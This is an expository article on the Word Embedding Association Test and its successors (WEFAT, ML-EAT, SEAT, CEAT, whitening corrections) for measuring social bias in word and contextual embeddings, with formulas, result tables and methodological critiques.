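# The Word Embedding Association Test and the bias tests built on it

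## How the Word Embedding Association Test is run on word vectors

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is a statistical test for stereotyped associations in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, and the journal *Science* published the final version of the paper in 2017. Researchers have since applied the same formula to sentences, images and speech. Together with WEAT, these tests are called embedding association tests, and they all share the formula's weaknesses.

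The test is modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998. In the IAT, participants sort words into categories as fast as they can. In one round, flowers share a response key with pleasant words, and insects share one with unpleasant words; another round reverses the pairing. Psychologists infer that people who sort faster in the first round associate pleasantness more strongly with flowers than with insects. They use the difference in speed to study attitudes that people do not report, or do not know they hold.

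Text has no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used the closeness of word vectors instead. An embedding algorithm processes a large body of text and gives each word a vector, typically of about 300 numbers, such that words with similar neighbours in the text get similar vectors. The embeddings in the 2017 study are static: a word has one fixed vector whatever sentence it stands in, and a word with two meanings has one vector for both. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

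$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

### The procedure

The tester first chooses four sets of words, called stimuli. Two are the targets, X and Y, for example flowers and insects, and they must be equal in size. The other two are the attributes, A and B, for example pleasant and unpleasant words. The test uses sets because many words have several meanings, so a single word represents a concept noisily. Caliskan and colleagues took their lists from earlier psychological studies. They dropped names that were too rare in the text to have a usable vector, and deleted names at random from the opposing set to keep the sizes equal. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) sets a minimum of eight stimuli per set, but one of the original ten tests has only six.

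Each target word $w$ then gets an association score, its mean similarity to A minus its mean similarity to B:

$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

A and B stay fixed from here on, so $s(w)$ is enough as a short form. The test statistic is the difference between the two targets' total scores:

$$S(X,Y)=\sum_{x\in X}s(x)-\sum_{y\in Y}s(y)$$

The effect size $d$ is the difference between their mean scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores together:

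$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w)}$$

Last comes a permutation test. The tester pools the target words, splits the pool into two equal halves $(X_i,Y_i)$ in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger statistic than the real one:

$$p=\Pr_i\left[S(X_i,Y_i)>S(X,Y)\right]$$

In the 2017 paper, the formula for the permutation test shuffles the target words, and later descriptions of the test match it. One sentence in the paper describes shuffling the attribute words instead, but anyone writing code should follow the formula.

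With eight words per target set, there are 12,870 splits, and a computer can go through them all. With 25, there are about 126 trillion, so testers draw a random sample. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which applies WEAT to job postings, uses 2,000 draws and a two-sided test, whereas the original WEAT's is one-sided.

### A worked example

Suppose each target set has two words. The association scores are 0.10 and 0.06 for X, and 0.02 and −0.02 for Y. The means are 0.08 and 0.00, so the numerator of $d$ is 0.08. The 2017 paper gives the denominator only as "std-dev", without specifying the sample or population standard deviation. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) specifies the sample standard deviation, which is 0.0516 here and gives $d=1.55$. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (Schröder,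 Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the population standard deviation, which is 0.0447 and gives $d=1.79$. The gap shrinks as the sets grow, but a report of a small test should include the formula used.

Either number looks enormous, but it rests on only four words. They can be split into two pairs in six ways, with statistics of 0.16, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. The real split has the largest, 0.16. Under the strict ">" of the formula, no split beats it and $p$ is zero, which makes no sense for so few words. It is safer to count the real split among the six, which makes $p$ 1/6, the lowest value possible with two words per set. With three words per set the minimum is 1/20, so a one-sided result below 0.05 needs at least four words per set.

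Schröder and colleagues prove that $d$, with the population formula, always lies between −2 and 2. It is then exactly twice the correlation between a word's score and its membership of X rather than Y, and a correlation always lies between −1 and 1. The sample formula lowers the maximum to 1.73 for four words and 1.94 for sixteen. The usual labels for effect sizes, 0.2 for small, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large, belong to a different scale because they assume division by the spread within each group. WEAT divides by the spread of all the words together, which the gap between the groups increases. In the example, the spread within each group is 0.02, and dividing by that would give an effect size of 4.

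The standardisation also discards the size of the scores and their overall lean towards A or B. Dividing all four scores by ten makes every difference a tenth of what it was, but $d$ stays at 1.79. Adding 0.10 to all four makes every word in both sets lean clearly towards A, and subtracting 0.20 instead makes every word lean towards B, but $d$ is still 1.79 in both cases.

$d$ can also be too low. If the two words in X score 0.10 and −0.10 and so do the two in Y, $d$ is zero even though every word leans toward one attribute set. Tight clustering of scores within each set raises $d$, so a higher value does not necessarily mean a stronger stereotype. When Schröder and colleagues tested job titles in DistilBERT, a small language model, they got a lower $d$ for the selection in which male-typed and female-typed titles were easier to tell apart. They conclude that WEAT is suited to confirming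 that a bias exists but not to measuring its size. Researchers nevertheless went on to use WEAT to predict bias elsewhere, through reasoning that *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) calls "a somewhat muddy logical journey".

### The 2017 results

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded a public set of pretrained vectors made with GloVe, an algorithm that derives vectors from how often words occur near each other, in this case within a window of ten words. The text was a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words). They ran ten tests, eight of which replicate a published IAT, and then repeated them on vectors made with a second algorithm, word2vec, from a Google News corpus of about 100 billion tokens.

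| Targets (words per set, GloVe) | Attributes | Human IAT $d$ | GloVe $d$ | word2vec $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects (25) | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons (25) | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| European-American / African-American names (32) | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| The same groups, names from a résumé experiment (16) | pleasant / unpleasant, 25 words each | none | 1.50 | 1.24 |
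| The same groups, names from a résumé experiment (16) | pleasant / unpleasant, 8 words each | none | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Male / female names (8) | career / family | 0.72 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts (8) | male / female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts (8) | male / female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease (6) | temporary / permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young / old people's names (8) | pleasant / unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

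All ten GloVe results were significant at the 0.05 level and in the direction of the human stereotype. The first two tests measure inoffensive associations, to check whether the method works.

The résumé names come from a field experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to 1,300 job advertisements and varied only the applicant's name. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview offer. Caliskan and colleagues present their result as support for the idea that implicit bias lies behind that gap. The support is modest because the test shows that the two groups of names appear near different words in web text, but doesn't show what the employers were thinking.

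Caliskan and colleagues rule out comparing the sizes of $d$ in WEAT and the IAT, because the two measure different things. GloVe's score of 1.81 on careers, against 0.72 for people, therefore doesn't mean that GloVe is two and a half times as sexist about careers as people are. In an IAT, the standard deviation reflects variation among human responses, here from some 39,000 people. In WEAT, the "subjects" are words, and the standard deviation reflects how much one name differs from another. The vectors average the writing of a very large, unrepresentative group of people, so they don't preserve the variation among them.

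In the word2vec column, seven of the ten values change by less than 0.3. The other three all come from tests that use people's names. The effect size falls from 1.41 to 0.58 in the main race test and from 1.28 to 0.72 in the short-list version, and the effect in the age test disappears. Caliskan and colleagues point to the smaller corpus, in which many of the names are rare and therefore have noisy vectors. An effect size applies to a particular set of vectors from a particular corpus, so one result cannot be treated as a measure of "the bias of English".

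### Reporting the components

Since $d$ carries no information about which way each target leans, Wolfe and colleagues proposed to report the parts as well. Their Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) has three levels. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT. Level 2 gives each target set $T$ an effect size of its own:

$$d_T=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}u(T,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}u(T,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}u(T,x)},\qquad u(T,x)=\operatorname{mean}_{t\in T}\cos(t,x)$$

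Here the permutation test does reshuffle the attribute words, because it compares A and B for a single target. Level 3 lists the mean and standard deviation of the raw cosines for each of the four target-attribute pairings. These values can also reveal anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow range of directions. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes a correction for it.

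The method changes the interpretation of several of the ten GloVe tests. In the age test, young people's names and old people's names both lean towards pleasant (1.09 and 0.94), although most readers would infer from the test's $d$ of 1.21 that old people's names are unpleasant. In the career test, female names lean strongly towards family (−1.39), while male names don't lean significantly either way (0.31). In the first two race tests, neither group of names leans significantly. Only the flowers-insects and instruments-weapons tests, neither of which is about social groups, show the pattern that people tend to assume, in which the first target is associated with the first attribute and the second target with the second.

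Mathematics words have a mean cosine similarity of 0.10 to male terms and 0.09 to female terms, while arts words have means of 0.23 and 0.24. These differences of only 0.01 produce a $d$ of about 1.05. African-American names have similarities of about zero to both pleasant and unpleasant words, which Wolfe and colleagues attribute to how rarely the names occur in the training text.

The components matter most when researchers track a bias over time. In vectors made from books decade by decade, $d$ for mathematics and arts falls to 0.07 around 1960 and climbs to 1.25 in the 1990s, so the bias appears to return to its 1920s level. But the separate Level 2 values for the 1990s are 0.38 for mathematics and −0.18 for arts, and neither is significant. With eight attribute words a side, these results are only weak evidence that there is no bias, but they do mean that the rise in $d$ is not enough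 to conclude that the bias returned.

### WEFAT: one word at a time

The 2017 study has a companion method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which looks for a relation between word vectors and facts about the world. It scores single words:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)}{\operatorname{std}_{x\in A\cup B}\cos(w,x)}$$

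The numerator is the association score from WEAT. The denominator is the spread of one word's similarities across the attribute words, whereas WEAT uses the spread of scores across target words. Each word gets an effect size that doesn't depend on the other target words, and the tester regresses a real-world quantity on it. Later papers call this word-level score the single-category test, SC-WEAT or SC-EAT. Level 2 of ML-EAT reduces to it when the target set has one member.

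Caliskan and colleagues compared how strongly each of 50 occupations was associated with female terms to the percentage of women in that occupation, using United States labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. The same comparison for androgynous names, using the percentage of each name's bearers who were women in the 1990 census, gave a correlation of 0.84. The researchers had to reduce multi-word job titles to single words ("chemical engineer" became "engineer"). They also removed the fifth of the names whose vectors were least typical of names, since a name such as Will is also an ordinary word.

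These strong correlations make it less clear whether the associations should be called "bias". A gender association for "nurse" may reflect the actual gender makeup of nurses or people's false beliefs about them, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two. A high correlation means only that occupations with more women tend to score as more female, not that the vectors reflect the proportions accurately.

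### Word lists and word frequency

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, partly because of how it handles word frequency. In GloVe and in skip-gram, the word2vec algorithm they study, a vector's length depends on how common the word is, and cosine similarity divides that length out. If the training text treats a word $w$ identically with respect to "male" and "female", its dot products with the two vectors are equal. But its cosines with them still differ unless the two words are equally common, so the neutral word gets a non-zero association score. For pairs like "man" and "woman", the frequencies are close enough for this to matter little, but they may not be for a list of pleasant words and a list of unpleasant ones.

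Some of this error remains in the full test because it varies from one target word to another. If it were the same for every target word, it would cancel when the tester subtracts Y from X. WEFAT and Level 2 of ML-EAT have no second target to subtract, so all of the error remains, which is a reason to be wary of treating zero on those scales as neutral.

The other part concerns the choice of words. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that "door" is more male than "curtain" when the attributes are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "woman" and "man". Both results have an effect size of 2 and a reported $p$ of 0.0. The demonstration is clever but somewhat unfair, because it uses one word per target set, and lists of eight or 25 words are harder to rig. With one word per set, $d$ is always 2 or −2, as they prove themselves. There are also only two possible splits, and the test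 counts only those with a strictly greater statistic than the real one, so $p$ can only be 0 or 0.5. If the real split is counted too, the "highly significant" results have $p=0.5$.

Longer lists do not remove the problem. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited works and found that the reasons for choosing them were often unclear. They also measured how close several published lists of female words lay to a vector for unpleasantness. The lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels but widely varying results for reviews of history and biography. The 2017 list of unpleasant words includes "poverty", "jail" and "divorce", so a group that often appears in reporting on poverty will score as unpleasant even if no writer has disparaged it.

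Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA) as a replacement. RIPA takes the difference between the vectors of a pair such as "man" and "woman", scales it to length one, and computes its dot product with the target word's vector, without dividing by the length of the word's vector. With several pairs, it uses the main direction their differences share. They argue that the choice of pair should then hardly matter. Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested this on 320 professions and ten gender pairs. The pairs' agreement on whether a profession is male or female was 0.42 for RIPA and 0.45 for WEAT's word score, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For example, RIPA classes "surgeon" as male with the pair "she/he" and as female with "woman/man". This evidence suggests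 that the weakness comes from relying on a single pair, and that changing the formula does not fix it.

*Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) also provides partial support for the original lists. Du and colleagues trained 32 sets of vectors for each combination of corpus and algorithm, varying only the random starting point, and found most gender scores acceptably stable. Words within the 2017 lists for mathematics, arts, science, career and family also mostly gave consistent scores, though the mathematics list was much less consistent on a history forum than on a science forum. Agreement between different scoring formulas was low. Stability does not show that a score measures the right thing, and Du and colleagues leave that question open.

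The permutation test holds the attribute words fixed, so it cannot show whether another list of pleasant words might have given a different result. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, object more broadly to averaging cosines before testing, because sets of cosines with very different spreads can have the same mean. They model the individual cosines instead and add control lists of neutral words and of ordinary human attributes. The resulting intervals are wide, and the differences between stereotyped and control words are mostly small. Testers can also use the control lists with the standard formula.

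Social scientists have used WEAT and related tests mainly to compare stereotypes across periods and languages. Often they study people nobody can survey, for example by using books printed over two centuries. They have also applied the tests to particular bodies of writing, including judicial opinions, song lyrics, medical notes and Wikipedia.

Word frequency distorts such comparisons most. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) made vectors from tweets for 214 American metropolitan areas and ran the race test on each. The scores correlated with residents' average IAT results at 0.23, and the relation held after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. When they then controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to White ones, the coefficient dropped to 0.06 and was no longer significant,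 and the links to four other measures of racial animus or segregation disappeared. Word vectors tend to place rare words near negative ones, so the test had largely been measuring how few Black people lived in an area. Frequency also distorts gender scores, in a way that depends on the algorithm. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) finds that frequent words score as more male in both GloVe and skip-gram vectors, while a measure computed directly from word co-occurrences does not lean strongly either way at any frequency. For comparing corpora, van Loon and colleagues advise controlling for the relative frequency of the target words or using vectors from which the effect of frequency has been removed.

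## Testing language models whose word vectors depend on context

WEAT needs one vector per word, but language models since about 2018 compute a new vector each time a word occurs. "Bank" gets one vector in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. The formula still works on these contextual embeddings, but the tester has to choose which sentences to put the words in and which vector to take from each sentence. Most published results come from small models of 2018 and 2019, chiefly ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, so they don't measure current systems. They are still useful because several teams tested the same models in different ways and often got conflicting scores.

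### Sentence vectors from neutral templates

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). The tester inserts each stimulus into short templates, such as "This is ..." or "... is here", and applies the WEAT formula to the sentence vectors. The templates carry as little meaning as possible so that the score reflects the inserted word rather than the contexts in which it usually appears. Many models return one vector per token (a word or part of a word), which the tester must combine or select from to get one vector per sentence. May and colleagues averaged the token vectors for ELMo, used the last token's vector for GPT, and used the vector of a special marker at the start of the text for BERT.

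May and colleagues tested seven sentence encoders. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of the words in a sentence. InferSent, GenSen and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) are designed to produce sentence vectors, and ELMo, GPT and BERT are language models. Besides the 2017 tests, they added two of their own. One tests for the "angry Black woman" stereotype by comparing the names of Black and white women. The other tests for a double bind that Heilman and colleagues had found in 2004. People see a woman who clearly succeeds in a typically male job as less likable than a similar man, and a woman whose success is ambiguous as less competent. To test the competence half, May and colleagues put men's and women's names into "... is an engineer" and adjectives into "The engineer is ...". As a control, they put the same names and adjectives into neutral templates.

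| Test | GloVe average | InferSent | GenSen | USE | ELMo (faulty code) | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.22 | 1.38 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| European-American / African-American names, pleasantness | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.32 | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male / female names, career and family | 1.74 | 1.69 | 1.63 | 0.83 | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
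| Angry Black woman | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.05 | −0.19 | 0.52 | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Competence, neutral templates | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Competence, engineer templates | 0.84 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.17 |

The older encoders mostly reproduce the biases reported in 2017 and the angry Black woman stereotype, while GPT and BERT show little apart from the harmless association of flowers with pleasant words. After correction for the number of tests, the only significant double-bind results come from the neutral control sentences. Those results link women's names with incompetence in general, which is different from a double bind in the workplace.

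Sentences gave more significant results than single words, although the effect sizes were usually smaller. In the averaged GloVe vectors, the race score was 1.41 for words and 0.52 for sentences, both significant. Sentences probably gave more significant results partly because the permutation test counts one name in several templates as several items. The extra sentences add no new names, so SEAT's p-values tend to overstate how well a result would carry over to other names.

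May and colleagues themselves doubted the test because of two patterns in their results. The mathematics-arts and science-arts tests have equally long word lists and cover much the same stereotype, so their p-values should be similar. For averaged GloVe vectors, both were $10^{-5}$, the lowest value the sampling allowed. But BERT gave $10^{-5}$ for mathematics and 0.14 for science, GenSen gave 0.12 and $10^{-3}$, and GPT gave 0.89 and $10^{-4}$. The second pattern was in ELMo's results on the three race tests. The p-values should have risen as the word lists got shorter, but they fell from 1 to 0.97 to $10^{-4}$.

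May and colleagues concluded that the encoders may not treat each word list as one coherent concept, so a result may not hold for other words. They suspected that the templates were less neutral than intended, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for these models. They held that SEAT can detect bias but not its absence, so the low scores of BERT and GPT don't show that those models were less biased.

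### A coding error, and what survives it

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran the test and found a bug in the SEAT code. The function that produces ELMo vectors expects a list of words, but the code passed it the sentence as one string, so ELMo read the sentence letter by letter. ELMo had looked nearly free of bias, but with the bug fixed it had some of the highest scores. Its score rose from 0.42 to 1.18 for flowers and insects, from −0.38 to 0.37 for race and from −0.38 to 1.38 for careers.

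The odd pattern in ELMo's race tests came from the faulty code, so it is not evidence about ELMo. Husse and Spitz did not rerun the two shorter race tests, so we don't know whether correct code would produce the same pattern. They did not rerun the mathematics and science tests either, but the bug affected only ELMo, so the mismatch in BERT, GenSen and GPT still holds.

BERT's scores also changed, though no bug affected them. Husse and Spitz's rerun gave a career score of 1.05, up from −0.34 in the original results for the version they compared, and a race score of 0.68, up from 0.02. They call these results "slightly diverging" and attribute the changes to cleaned-up templates and differences in the model version. That understates the problem, because if cleaning up the templates can change a score by more than 1, a single SEAT result is weak evidence.

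### The word's own vector

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the vector of the inserted word instead of the whole sentence. They argued that the rest of the sentence can obscure a bias in a sentence vector. In the base version of BERT, the science-arts score was 0.11 for sentence vectors and 1.02 for word vectors. Some other scores were lower for word vectors. GPT's score on men's and women's names and stereotyped occupations was 1.74 for sentence vectors and 0.10 for word vectors. Tan and Celis recommend testing both. They built on the SEAT code, so their ELMo results contain the same bug.

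Husse and Spitz compared the two kinds of vector in templates and in real sentences, which they took from comments on the discussion site Reddit. These are their scores for BERT:

| Test | Sentence vector, templates | Word vector, templates | Sentence vector, Reddit | Word vector, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 0.93 | 1.08 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Race (names) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
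| Career / family | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

A tester could report almost any level of racial bias, up to "large", from this one model. The choice of stimuli matters as much. When Husse and Spitz replaced the names with group terms such as "Irish American" and "Nigerian American", the word-vector race score in templates fell from 0.81 to −0.45. Across their eight tests on BERT, sentence-vector and word-vector scores in templates had a correlation of −0.44. Eight tests are too few for a precise estimate, but two versions of the same measurement should have a strong positive correlation.

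Husse and Spitz recommend word vectors because sentence vectors generally gave scores that were lower and less often significant. BERT's career score in templates is an exception. They also point out that the word lists come from a test of words, which is a better reason.

### Sampling contexts from real text

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped the templates altogether. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) treats a bias as a distribution of scores over contexts:

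1. Collect sentences that contain each stimulus. Guo and Caliskan used 500 million Reddit comments from 2014.
2. Run the sentences through the model and save the stimulus's own vector from each.
3. Pick one saved vector at random for every stimulus, and compute the WEAT effect size $d_i$.
4. Repeat this $N=10{,}000$ times and pool the results.

For the pooling they used a random-effects model, a method from medicine and psychology for combining studies whose true effects may differ. The pooled effect size is a weighted average:

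$$d_{\text{pooled}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i d_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}v_i},\qquad v_i=\frac{1}{V_i+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the estimated variance between draws and $V_i$ is the variance within a draw. Guo and Caliskan set $V_i$ to the square of the standard deviation in the denominator of $d_i$. This is odd because a meta-analyst would normally use the sampling variance of $d_i$, which is on a different scale. Association scores are small differences between cosines, so $V_i$ is likely to be tiny compared with the variance between draws. If so, the weights are nearly equal and the pooled score is close to a plain average.

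ELMo was the most biased of the four models, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. The gap was widest in a test comparing the names of Mexican American women and European American men on stereotyped traits, where ELMo scored 1.51 and GPT-2 scored −0.32. Guo and Caliskan suggest that GPT-2 adapts its vectors more closely to each context, which leaves less of a general stereotype. They could not test GPT-3 because its developer did not give outsiders access to its vectors, a problem with any closed model.

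### What significance means in CEAT

The p-value in CEAT comes from dividing the pooled score by its standard error, $1/\sqrt{\sum v_i}$. The tester chooses the number of draws, and the standard error shrinks as that number grows. If the draws have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the pooled score is 0.02, $p$ is about 0.2 with 1,000 draws and about 0.00006 with 10,000, even though the model, the words and the size of the bias are the same.

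The effect appears in the published results, where BERT's score of 0.02 on the race test with short attribute lists has a p-value below $10^{-7}$. Guo and Caliskan list five results that are significant with 10,000 draws but not with 1,000, and three of these have scores of about 0.01 in magnitude. The list also includes GPT-2's score of −0.32, which should be clearly significant with either number of draws under their formula, so the list may contain a mistake.

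A tiny p-value doesn't guarantee that the measured bias will keep the same direction when the sentences change. Guo and Caliskan ran each test once with randomly drawn sentences and once with a fixed set that all four models shared. On the main race test, GPT-2 scored −0.19 with the random sentences and 0.09 with the fixed ones, and both results had p-values below $10^{-30}$.

The p-value tests only whether the average over the sampled contexts differs from exactly zero for these particular words. With enough draws, the difference will nearly always be significant, so the finding that CEAT detects every tested bias is much weaker than it sounds. Reporting the pooled score with the spread of the draws is more informative. A tester who wants to know whether the result depends on a few names can average each word's association score over its contexts and run WEAT's ordinary permutation test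 on the words.

Husse and Spitz mostly reproduced the CEAT scores, although GPT-2's career score fell from 0.34 to 0.03. On a test of African American women's names, GPT-2's score changed from −0.19 to 0.48. They attribute the reversal to compound test words such as "fried-chicken", which they kept whole but Guo and Caliskan had shortened to "chicken".

### Finding intersectional stereotypes

Intersectional biases are stereotypes about people who belong to two groups at once, such as African American women. Some of them apply to neither group separately. Guo and Caliskan built two methods to find intersectional biases in static GloVe vectors. Intersectional Bias Detection scores each candidate trait with the WEFAT formula, comparing the trait's closeness to one group's names, such as those of African American women, with its closeness to each other group's names. It flags a trait when any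 of these scores passes a threshold. Emergent Intersectional Bias Detection then removes flagged traits that also fit African Americans in general or women in general.

Guo and Caliskan tested the methods on 98 words. These were traits that participants in an earlier psychological study had named as stereotypes of particular groups, plus some unrelated words. The first method sorted the words with 81.6% accuracy for African American women and 82.7% for Mexican American women. The emergent version reached 84.7% and 65.3%. These figures look excellent next to the "random" rates that Guo and Caliskan give for comparison, which are 14.3%, 13.3%, 9.2% and 6.1% respectively.

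Those rates are the wrong baseline. Each equals the share of the 98 words that belong to a group's list, which for African American women is 14 words. A program that flagged nothing would be right about the other 84 and reach 85.7% accuracy, which is higher than the method's. Flagging nothing also beats the method in the other three cases. The method does find real stereotypes, which such a program cannot, but accuracy is a poor way to show this when so few of the words are on each list. Guo and Caliskan also chose the thresholds on the same 98 words, so the method would probably do worse on new words.

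Guo and Caliskan report that intersectional biases are the strongest in all the models they tested with the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). Of the 16 intersectional scores, 13 were significant in the stereotyped direction, compared with 8 of 12 for race. But the intersectional tests use traits that people had already named as stereotypes of those groups, while the race tests use general words for pleasant and unpleasant things. The intersectional tests also contrast groups that differ in both race and gender. We would expect this design to produce larger scores, so the larger scores can't establish that the models treat intersectional groups worse.

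### Crowded vectors and whitening

GPT-2's low CEAT scores probably don't mean it is free of human prejudice, because the model failed two checks on the method. It scored only 0.14 for flowers and insects, and −0.27 for musical instruments and weapons, as if weapons were more pleasant.

Anisotropy is a likely cause. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki measured the mean cosine similarity between randomly sampled vectors. It was 0.06 for word2vec, 0.82 for BERT and 0.997 for GPT-2, whose vectors nearly all point the same way. The test is distorted by a few directions in which the vectors vary enormously. These directions dominate every cosine, so if the word lists happen to differ along them, the score reflects that difference and hides the association of interest. A uniform rise in similarity would not distort the score, because it cancels when the tester subtracts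 one attribute set from the other.

Whitening is a standard correction. The tester collects a large reference sample, here up to 100,000 vectors per model, and computes its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each stimulus vector $x$ then becomes

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

In the whitened space the reference vectors vary equally in every direction, and the tester runs WEAT as usual. Ono and colleagues chose the version of whitening that changes the original vectors least. To check that it preserves meaning, they compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity. For GPT-2, the correlation on one set of ratings rose from 0.26 to 0.62, so its raw cosines had carried little information about meaning. For word2vec, which had little anisotropy, whitening made almost no difference.

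They ran the ten original tests on seven models, or 70 model-test pairs. Twelve significant results disappeared, ten new ones emerged and 48 kept their status. These are some of the effect sizes before and after whitening:

| Test | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 0.25 → 1.13 | 0.69 → 1.10 | 0.87 → 1.26 |
| Instruments / weapons | −0.87 → 1.05 | 0.34 → 1.11 | 0.11 → 0.81 |
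| Race, main test | 1.24 → 0.57 | 0.55 → −0.30 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Race, résumé names, long lists | 0.94 → −0.33 | 1.19 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.51 |
| Mathematics / arts, gender | −0.58 → 0.69 | 1.54 → 1.51 | 0.03 → 0.68 |
| Science / arts, gender | −0.54 → 0.81 | 0.48 → 1.15 | −0.28 → 0.50 |

The first two rows are the best argument for whitening, because all three models now pass the checks. The last two concern the SEAT anomaly that the coding error did not explain. BERT's raw vectors again show a strong gender association for mathematics and a weak one for science, and after whitening both are strong and significant. Although this setup used word vectors and a different version of BERT, the result supports the suspicion of May and colleagues that cosine similarity caused the anomaly.

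Race effects shrank in 13 of the 21 pairs, and eight of the 12 lost results were race tests. Those eight are not all independent, because two of the three race tests use the same names. A lower score also doesn't prove that the original was an artefact, since whitening compresses whatever varies most, and in some models that may include a real association. In a version of RoBERTa retrained to produce sentence vectors, the instruments-weapons score dropped from 1.47 to 0.15, which is surely a loss of signal. Ono and colleagues advise reporting both scores. They did not test how the results depend on the reference text or on a constant they added for numerical stability.

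The same geometry may explain why GPT-2 is at the bottom of the CEAT ranking. This explanation fits the failed checks well, since raw GPT-2 vectors fail them in both studies and whitened ones pass. It fits the race tests less well, since raw vectors score 1.24 in the whitening study and −0.19 in CEAT. One difference between the studies is that Ono and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences, whereas each CEAT draw uses a single sentence per word. Single vectors are noisier, and noise widens the spread that $d$ divides by, so a model whose vectors vary more with context can score lower with the same average bias. Ono and colleagues did not rerun CEAT, and its ranking of models is not safe to cite until someone does.

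*Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) warns that averaging contextual vectors into one static vector may distort their associations, and adds a second measure that trains a linear classifier directly on the contextual vectors.

### Alternatives to cosine similarity

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (Kurita, Vyas and colleagues, 2019) uses BERT's predictions instead of vectors. The tester blanks out the target in a sentence such as "... is filthy" and records the probability that BERT gives to each target word. The tester then divides this by the word's probability when the attribute is also blank, to correct for words that BERT tends to predict anyway. Kurita and colleagues found this method more consistent than cosine similarity, but Husse and Spitz found the opposite. Rare words got probabilities so low that the calculation failed, and the flowers-insects score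 was 0.41 with drastically simplified target lists and 0.09 with the full ones.

Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (*Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, 2023) kept the vectors but replaced cosine similarity with projection onto a valence direction, a line in the vector space that runs from unpleasant to pleasant. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, 2026) applied the method to four newer models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. The classifier's weights form a vector $v$, and the valence of any other vector $E$ is the dot product $E\cdot v$.

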